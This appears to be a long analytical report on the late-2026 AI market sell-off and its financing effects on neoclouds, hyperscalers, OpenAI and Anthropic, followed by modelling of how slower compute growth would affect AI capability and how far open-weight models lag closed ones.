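The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) put the month's loss among the exchange's largest companies at over $2 trillion. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had raised their spending forecasts while borrowing costs were rising, and investors doubted the returns would come quickly enough. Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record on 29 October, after disappointing search advertising results and a steep rise in its cash burn.

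November was worse. CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year* reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.28% on 20 November alone, which left it 18% below its record. Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% since 6 October. Some of the causes had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and Reuters had reported that US regulators were investigating the company's accounting.

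By early December investors' mood was improving, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Lenders remained cautious.

A fall in a company's share price makes it more expensive to raise new cash, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. A company raising $10 billion by selling shares must sell twice as many if the price has halved, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business.

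### The neoclouds

The trouble was worst among neoclouds, which depend on repeated borrowing. CoreWeave, one of the largest, rents chips to Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. In mid-October, Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called the company's slide one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI build-out. According to a Barron's column that Mint republished in November, CoreWeave's share price had nearly halved since 6 October. Convertible debt it had issued in September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar, so a lender who sold would have lost a third of the money.

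CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* gave the yield on CoreWeave's 2030 bonds as about 15.2%. Insuring its debt against default for five years cost 11.35% of the insured sum each year. If lenders recover 40% after a default, as is usually assumed, the insurer pays the other 60% and breaks even when the chance of default is about 19% a year (11.35 divided by 0.6), or a little over 60% across the five years. The true odds are probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

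Yields like these raise the cost of new capacity. The illustrative $40,000 chip from earlier has to earn $1.25 an hour if its owner borrows at 9% over five years, and $1.42 if the rate is 15.2%.

CNA's *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges* reported on 10 November that CoreWeave had raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $2 billion, to $37 billion. The company was largely sold out through 2027, and the value of its signed contracts had grown from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. It said it would not take on unsecured debt at current yields and needed less than $5 billion of additional capital through 2027, because its customers' payments would cover its debts.

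That plan depends on customers paying on time and on lenders becoming less nervous before CoreWeave has to refinance many of its loans. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September. If it had to refinance all of that at 15.2%, the interest would be about $7.1 billion a year, more than half of the $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion of revenue it expected in 2026.

Among other neoclouds, the Australian company Firmus withdrew its stock market listing in October, while Nscale seemed to be going ahead with its own. The chief executive of Nebius described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed", according to Mint. But CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale had all raised money in August and September, so they could keep building for a while without new loans.

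### Borrowing by the largest companies

Bigger companies could still borrow, and several hurried to do so. Oracle had said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but in early November it sold $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares. Microsoft borrowed $25 billion in its first bond sale since 2017, a day after reporting that its operations still brought in more cash than it spent on investments.

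Világgazdaság put AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The largest cloud companies issued $279 billion of that, over two and a half times their 2025 total. Investors increasingly distinguished between borrowers with steady cash flow and those that relied on outside funding. Over three months, the extra interest that lenders demanded rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 points for Oracle. On $10 billion of new debt, Oracle's increase would add $178 million a year to its interest bill.

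Meta has one of the strongest credit ratings in the industry, but it too came under pressure. On 30 October the rating agency S&P Global kept Meta's rating at AA− and changed its outlook from stable to negative, a warning that it might lower the rating later. Ma (2026), in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*, set out the agency's forecasts:

| Meta | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $140 billion | Over $225 billion | $252 billion |
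| Cash left after that spending | −$22 billion | −$71 billion | −$39 billion |

The shortfalls add up to $132 billion. Reuters reported that Meta planned to raise $97.5 billion, about three quarters of that. S&P was also concerned that Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from its investments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to other companies, whereas Meta would have to earn most of its money back through better advertising and new AI products. Meta disputed the assessment.

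### OpenAI's smaller round

OpenAI began raising money while investors were still enthusiastic. In October it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that it had lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and that some investors had reduced their commitments. CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports* adds that OpenAI expected to raise less than $20 billion in the first part of the round.

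OpenAI had secured $11 billion in the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc*. The round, led by investors from the United Arab Emirates, was still open at the beginning of November, and OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy individuals. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B* reported that the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the Emirates.

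The valuation was lower than the company had hoped but still 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. OpenAI was also competing for many of the same institutional investors as Anthropic, which was about to list its shares.

OpenAI needed the money because its costs had grown faster than it had planned. The Information reported that the company might spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecasts, even though its expected revenue had risen to $35 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Both revenue figures can be right, because the annualised one scales a recent period's sales up to a full year.

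At $45 billion a year, $11 billion lasts about three months, and the full $30 billion would have lasted eight months. The March round would last more than two and a half years at that rate, assuming OpenAI had received all of it. A disappointing autumn was therefore unlikely to force immediate cuts. It mattered more for OpenAI's expansion, because its planned spending on compute is several times what it raised in March. The Taiwanese udn article *AI太燒錢 Anthropic、OpenAI、Meta三大咖遭嚴格檢驗* noted that the worse terms did not yet mean that OpenAI had held back its purchases.

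### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised far more money than OpenAI during the same sell-off. It sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had originally proposed, and they began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic before fees and the remaining $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia. Anthropic estimated that the two sales would bring it $104.8 billion after costs. Google's and AMD's purchases, worth $12.5 billion together, counted towards investments they had already promised, so they were not evidence of new confidence in the company.

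The banks that ran the sale also had an option to buy extra shares. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) calculates that this could bring the total raised to $93.5 billion, which is why some accounts give a higher figure.

The sell-off still lowered Anthropic's valuation. In early October prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers, but after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November most were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The final offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised to employees and others. Its shares closed at about $97 on the first day of trading and $88.91 on the second, still 7% above the offer price.

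Together with the $132 billion Anthropic held at the end of September, the new money comes to about $237 billion. If the company's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, this would cover the gap between revenue and compute payments after September 2027 for nearly five years, compared with under three for the $132 billion alone. Some of the money will go on taxes, hiring and other costs, which would shorten that period.

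Anthropic's credit was weaker than its share sale suggests. National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns* cites a Financial Times report that Blackstone, which was arranging finance for Anthropic's chips, had warned investors that the company might initially be rated below investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds can buy little or no debt with such a rating, so Anthropic would then have to pay more interest or rely more on suppliers such as Broadcom to guarantee its debts.

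### What companies cut and what they kept

Between 26 October and 20 November, Anthropic, SpaceX, Microsoft and Oracle together raised about $192 billion by selling shares or borrowing, though SpaceX also needs money for rockets. Strong companies could still raise capital, while weaker ones had to pay more or wait. The predicted order of cuts was drawn up for a much more severe loss of funding, and few of those cuts followed.

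| Predicted cut | October to early December 2026 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | Large companies kept or raised their plans, with hints of delays | Finance, for some neoclouds; otherwise unclear |
| Large training runs | Anthropic postponed its next one by at least six weeks | Safety, by its own account |
| Free and subsidised products | Unclear | Unclear |
| Small application companies | Unclear | Unclear |
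| Paid serving | Continued, with new models on sale | None |

The spending plans for 2026 barely changed. Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq-100 On Track For First Monthly Loss Since July* listed about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, around $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon and Alphabet had given the same figures in July, so the increases Reuters reported may be for later years.

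There were also signs of restraint. CNA reported that the big cloud companies' results hinted at delayed data centres and a slower rise in spending, neither of which amounts to cancelling projects. According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article from the hedge fund database HedgeCo, several large technology companies gave spending figures or forecasts below analysts' estimates. A company can raise its forecast and still fall short of those estimates, so these accounts don't necessarily conflict. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had tightened its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale while concentrating on building its own data centres. If those projects shrink, Microsoft's construction may replace some of the lost capacity.

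The rent for AI servers was rising because customers wanted more than suppliers had. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models, told investors that usage had increased as a result, and suggested that it might cut prices again. If both trends continue, labs that rent servers at current rates will keep less of each dollar they earn. The higher rents had not yet reached users, at least through the prices of those models.

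OpenAI tightened its subscription limits and closed the Sora app in the spring, so the autumn sell-off cannot have caused either change. Later changes of this kind are harder to trace, because financial reporters cover bonds more closely than chatbot usage limits, and small start-ups can fail unnoticed.

AI companies kept releasing products during the sell-off. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which probably raised the best available capability. Around the start of December, Amazon introduced an open-weight model called Ergo, Alphabet introduced a model that predicts how human cells respond to treatments, and Meta began selling a $299 wearable AI assistant. Work on all of these had started well before October, so the releases show only that these companies still had enough money to complete nearly finished products.

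### Safety delays and money

Anthropic's postponed training run looks like the second cut in the predicted order. Világgazdaság suggested that slowing down could please shareholders by letting the company focus on earning more from its existing models.

But lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay. Anthropic had just raised over $100 billion when it announced the postponement on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down on 12 September, more than three weeks before the shares peaked. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company was also training sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make their weights harder to steal, which is unlikely to save money. OpenAI's training pause also began before the sell-off.

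The delay may still have been easier for Anthropic to accept because investors had become less impressed by spending. Nobody outside the company can tell how much that mattered.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition can stop even a well-funded data centre. Residents object to the water and power data centres use, and slowing or ending their construction was one of the most prominent issues in November's US midterm elections, according to Mint. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had long supported data centres, and the state's tax exemptions for them were worth an estimated $9 billion over six years. He became much more critical of them during the campaign but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted more local control over new permits and more concessions from owners.

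Hinojosa would not take office until January, and she said that permits already issued would not be affected, so her election cannot explain the delays that companies were hinting at in October. It could have a considerable effect on later projects, which in many places will depend on who won county and city elections. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told Reuters that he expected "a pacing issue" across the industry but no material change in how his company builds.

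Investors also reacted to the elections, so tight credit and local opposition are partly connected. A company that expects trouble with permits may find it harder to borrow, and a shortage of finance may give local opponents more time to organise. But expensive credit mainly hurts neoclouds, while a county can also block a company as large as Amazon. The Barron's column argued that restrictions might help the largest cloud companies by forcing them all to spend less at once and letting them charge more for the servers they already had, a cost that would fall on labs and their customers.

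### Eight weeks of evidence

The episode lasted about eight weeks, from the October peak to early December. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If a similar company failed to place an order in October 2026, it would be short of servers between October 2027 and April 2028, and its users would notice nothing before then.

Demand may also fall before that. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, up from $33 billion in all of 2025. Yet the chip executive Hock Tan said in October that "most companies out there cannot find any bloody return on investment". If he is right and those customers cut back in 2027, they would do so while the industry was paying for the data centres it kept building through the sell-off.

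## What slower growth in computing power would do to capability

A lab that ordered too few servers in late 2026 would probably still have more chips in 2028 than when it placed the order, though fewer than it had planned. Tighter finance is therefore more likely to slow the growth of computing power than to reduce the total.

### Effective compute

A new model can be better than the last because its developer used more training compute or used it more efficiently, through better network designs, training procedures or data. Researchers combine the two into one number called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If new methods let a developer reach last year's level of ability with a third of the compute, the efficiency factor has tripled.

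People usually call growth in this factor algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a bit of a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better training data.

### How compute could set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used effective compute to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Their symbols are:

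- *Y*, the time horizon;
- *C*, the compute that goes into training a model;
- *E*, the compute that goes into research experiments;
- *A*, the efficiency factor;
- *t*, time in years.

The time horizon depends on effective compute, so Y = F(AC), where F is some smooth function. Researchers raise A by running experiments, at a speed of

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. Both λ and β are positive. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

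g_A = k × E^λ / A^β.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E, then g_A settles where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which is when λg_E = βg_A, or g_A = (λ/β)g_E. The rate at which algorithms improve is then proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this framework, that can happen only if Y is proportional to (AC)^γ for some constant γ. If labs also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

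g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take λ/β to be about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, the horizon's growth rate g_Y is about 0.89 times g, the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The equation for A leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The omission matters more if AI systems can do the research, which the simple version assumes they cannot.

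### A check on two families of models

If Y is proportional to (AC)^γ, then models of different sizes built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ mainly in size. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

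A single slope fitted all 30 data points with an R² of 0.906 when each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level. R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, so 1 would be perfect. The largest models fell a little below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the big ones, and correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

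The line held across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the test included only two families, and the paper doesn't present the result as decisive. It also tested only the link between effective compute and the horizon, not the assumption that algorithms improve in step with experimental compute.

### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using press reports of OpenAI's projected compute spending. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

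Slower growth delays harder milestones more. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, and one that was six years away arrives four years late. An 80% success rate is harder to reach than 50%, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

The delays would be even longer if returns to compute are diminishing. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the Llama and Qwen data raised R² to 0.972 and increased the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

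### Why the horizon would not shrink

Suppose a lab's training compute halves over a year while its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the annual rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate. The next model has 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 times the effective compute of the last one, and its horizon is about 29% longer.

The proportional formula describes only the steady state that A approaches while compute is growing, so putting a negative growth rate into it to predict a shrinking horizon would be a mistake. If research compute halved every year, the formula would imply that algorithms become 48% less efficient each year, as if researchers were forgetting what they knew. But dA/dt is positive whenever E is above zero, so A keeps rising, however slowly.

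The table gives a rough calculation of the effective compute of a newly trained model, compared with one trained just before the change, if training and experimental compute follow the same path. It uses β = 1 and λ = 0.95, which are illustrative values with the right ratio, and starts with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year. With β = 1, a constant amount of experimental compute adds a constant amount to A each year instead of multiplying it by a constant factor.

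| Years later | Compute stays flat | Compute halves at once, then stays flat | Compute shrinks steadily by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

With flat compute, the time horizon would grow by about 45% in the first year and 2.5-fold over five years, compared with more than 300-fold over five years at the old pace. That is a severe slowdown, but a 12-hour horizon would still lengthen to 30 hours.

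In the other two columns, some new models are weaker than old ones. After a sudden halving of compute, a lab would need about a year and a half to beat its previous best model. If compute kept shrinking, the lab's new models would stop beating its previous best within the first year. But the lab would still have the old weights and no reason to replace a strong model with a weaker one. Best existing capability would therefore stay level, and so would best available capability, as long as somebody could afford to keep serving the old model.

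A lab could also protect its final training runs by cutting experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. If that compute had halved, OpenAI could have kept the final runs at full size by giving them 20% of what remained. Compute for experiments would have shrunk by more than half, so the next model would have been about as good as planned, but later models would have been worse than planned.

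### Why algorithmic progress may need bigger computers

Algorithmic gains could fade faster than in the table, because many of them help only at large scale. Most current language models use a network design called the Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach higher accuracy. At the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, the gain was about 77-fold.

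An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to have come from using a few good designs on ever larger computers. Epoch AI cautions that these experiments were tiny, and that applying their results at frontier scale means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

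Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea. In the symbols used here, capability equals min(A, C) × C, so better algorithms (A) help only until A equals compute (C). If C is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute were frozen, capability would stop improving once A reached C. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that if compute were scarce, labs might get around this limit by looking for methods that suit small computers. They may have found methods that suit large ones because their computers kept getting larger.

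Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks for their models. A loss of funding could therefore slow the progress that comes from better data, even if the labs kept all their chips.

### How much of the progress is algorithmic

Nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the widely used estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, with a warning against extrapolating because some gains depend on scale. The 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill and colleagues has a 95% interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold, but it measures progress in matching an existing level of ability,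 which may be easier than reaching a new one.

Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year. If it stopped growing and algorithms at first kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow 45% as fast as before on the 3.5-fold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress and 60% as fast on the tenfold estimate. A higher estimate therefore means a milder slowdown at the start, but it doesn't show how long the gains would last.

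### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more computing power than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations to keep to that trend.

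Labs were able to spend less on pre-training because they improved post-training, the stage that follows it. Post-training used to get about 1% of the compute. From September 2024, labs trained models to reason by having them practise on large numbers of problems, and using more compute for this brought large gains. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training gave about the same performance.

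This doesn't contradict the model above, because OpenAI's total research compute was growing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI ran more experiments, found better methods and needed a smaller final run.

Scaling up post-training alone also has a limit. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would cost as much as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

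### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The model's central prediction, that horizons grow in proportion to compute, has not held up well since 2024. METR's horizon estimates doubled about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, whereas Whitfill and colleagues had started from a doubling time of seven months. Compute would have had to grow about 7-fold a year, instead of 3.7-fold, to explain the difference.

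Growth in computing power doesn't seem to have slowed at Anthropic or OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These figures are an imperfect guide to research compute because they include the compute used to serve customers, and because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than in 2023.

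Reasoning methods and better data probably explain part of the acceleration. Models also use more compute when they answer, which the equations don't include. The horizon has therefore depended on more than the growth of research compute, so slower compute growth could slow progress less than the forecast implies while these other sources of progress last.

At the faster trend of 4.7 months per doubling, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of work (about 167 hours) in the summer of 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins, so this milestone would hardly be delayed. Milestones for longer tasks and higher reliability would still fall in the slow period.

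### AI systems that speed up AI research

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress might continue or even accelerate on a fixed amount of compute. A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback loop must be to sustain itself.

They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
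- the gain in research effort for each extra point on Epoch's index, which is the unknown;
- the gain on Epoch's index when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, about 6.5 points.

The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so each extra index point has to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had when it launched Claude Code in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which the authors think is very likely too high. Even if it were true, the gain spread over those 16 points would be 9% a point, giving the loop about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

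Below the threshold, the loop speeds up research but can't replace growth in compute, so progress would still gradually slow if inputs were fixed. Above the threshold, a compute freeze might not slow progress at all. The strength of the loop is therefore the most important unknown in predicting what a loss of funding would do.

The loop appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code that represented very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

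Other evidence suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas quickly. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain.

Automated researchers also need compute, both to think and to run experiments, so a shortage would hold them back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance this would not stop AI-driven progress from accelerating. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, and no experiment has settled the question.

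### When compute growth might slow

Compute growth may slow even without a financial crisis. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. Renting a few thousand chips takes days, but building a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. On these assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on the old trend.

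Training runs could keep growing quickly for a little while after growth in total computing power slows. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing the compute used in them fivefold a year for one or two more years by moving compute out of experiments. Labs can also take chips from other users, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if their use tripled each year, they would take up the rest in under 18 months.

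Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data. That is about 3.3-fold a year over four years or 2.6-fold a year over five, compared with about fivefold a year recently. They also warn that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to generate revenue, which would make progress depend more on algorithms.

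### Forecasts of a plateau

Bengio and colleagues find little expert agreement on whether progress will level off, continue or accelerate by 2030. In the most pessimistic OECD scenario they present, AI systems in 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but still make things up and need a lot of human help. A large drop in investment is one possible cause. The scenario's historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

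In a milder scenario, progress slows but continues, as antibiotic discovery did after the 1960s. Investors see lower returns and stop paying for such rapid growth in compute.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, expects something closer to the milder scenario. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In February, he thought labs could still increase reasoning training about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising for a while, partly because labs were using more compute on each answer. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his forecast.

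His pessimism rests on how much compute each improvement takes. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. An increase that large takes about nine years if compute grows fivefold a year, and 15 years if it grows 2.5-fold. However, a small drop in error can make a model much more useful.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success first. At that slower pace, progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT's launch could take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* also predicts that current trends will slow by default, citing limits on experimental compute and real-world data.

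Progress might plateau first in work that benchmarks don't cover. Ord points out that reasoning training works only where a computer can check the answer and where labs care enough to pay for it. Scores in mathematics and programming could therefore keep rising for some time after progress had stalled in work that is hard to check.

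## What would stay usable after a collapse

In a severe collapse, the companies that own the strongest closed models might fail or stop serving them. The public would then depend on open-weight models. Optimists argue that these models limit how far AI capability could fall. They assume that the published files will survive, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, that enough chips exist to run them, and that enough people know how. If all four assumptions hold, a collapse would only return the public to the level that closed models had reached some months earlier.

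### The files

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute worries that criminals can keep their copies, but its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a provider can't change or retire a model that others are running themselves. Storing the weights is also cheap. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one hard drive.

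This is the safest of the four premises, but the weights are only part of what a developer has. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers usually keep their training data and training code private. People who had only the weights could run and adapt a model, but would struggle to build a successor.

### How far behind they are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the latest closed model that the best open-weight model can match, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI did this with its general index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. UK AISI tested only cyber skills, as Epoch did in a later study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared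 results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI (2026) | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
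| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch's four-month lag comes from a lenient test. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

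Private benchmarks probably give a fairer picture, because developers can train towards questions they can see. Epoch adds that closed labs don't always release their best models, so the true gap may be even larger. But companies that host open-weight models sometimes introduce subtle faults, which would lower the models' scores and make the gap look larger than it is.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. UK AISI found that on 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the same simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the strongest model at cyber tasks when it was new. UK AISI warns against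 applying these results to other abilities.

A single release can change how Chinese and American models compare. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. By late autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap came from new tests in the index on which Chinese models do poorly.

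These averages don't measure what users would lose. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on an earlier version of the same index, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Fable 5 already scored 60, so users forced to switch from it to GLM-5.2 would have lost 9 points. For demanding work, it seems safer to assume that open-weight models are six to ten months behind than four.

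### The chips

A common older type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 of these chips just to hold its weights. At half a byte each, it needs seven but loses some accuracy. The table uses the earlier illustrative price of $40,000 a chip.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | $520,000 |
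| 1 trillion, half a byte each | 500 GB | 7 | $280,000 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), half a byte each | 1,400 GB | 18 | $720,000 |
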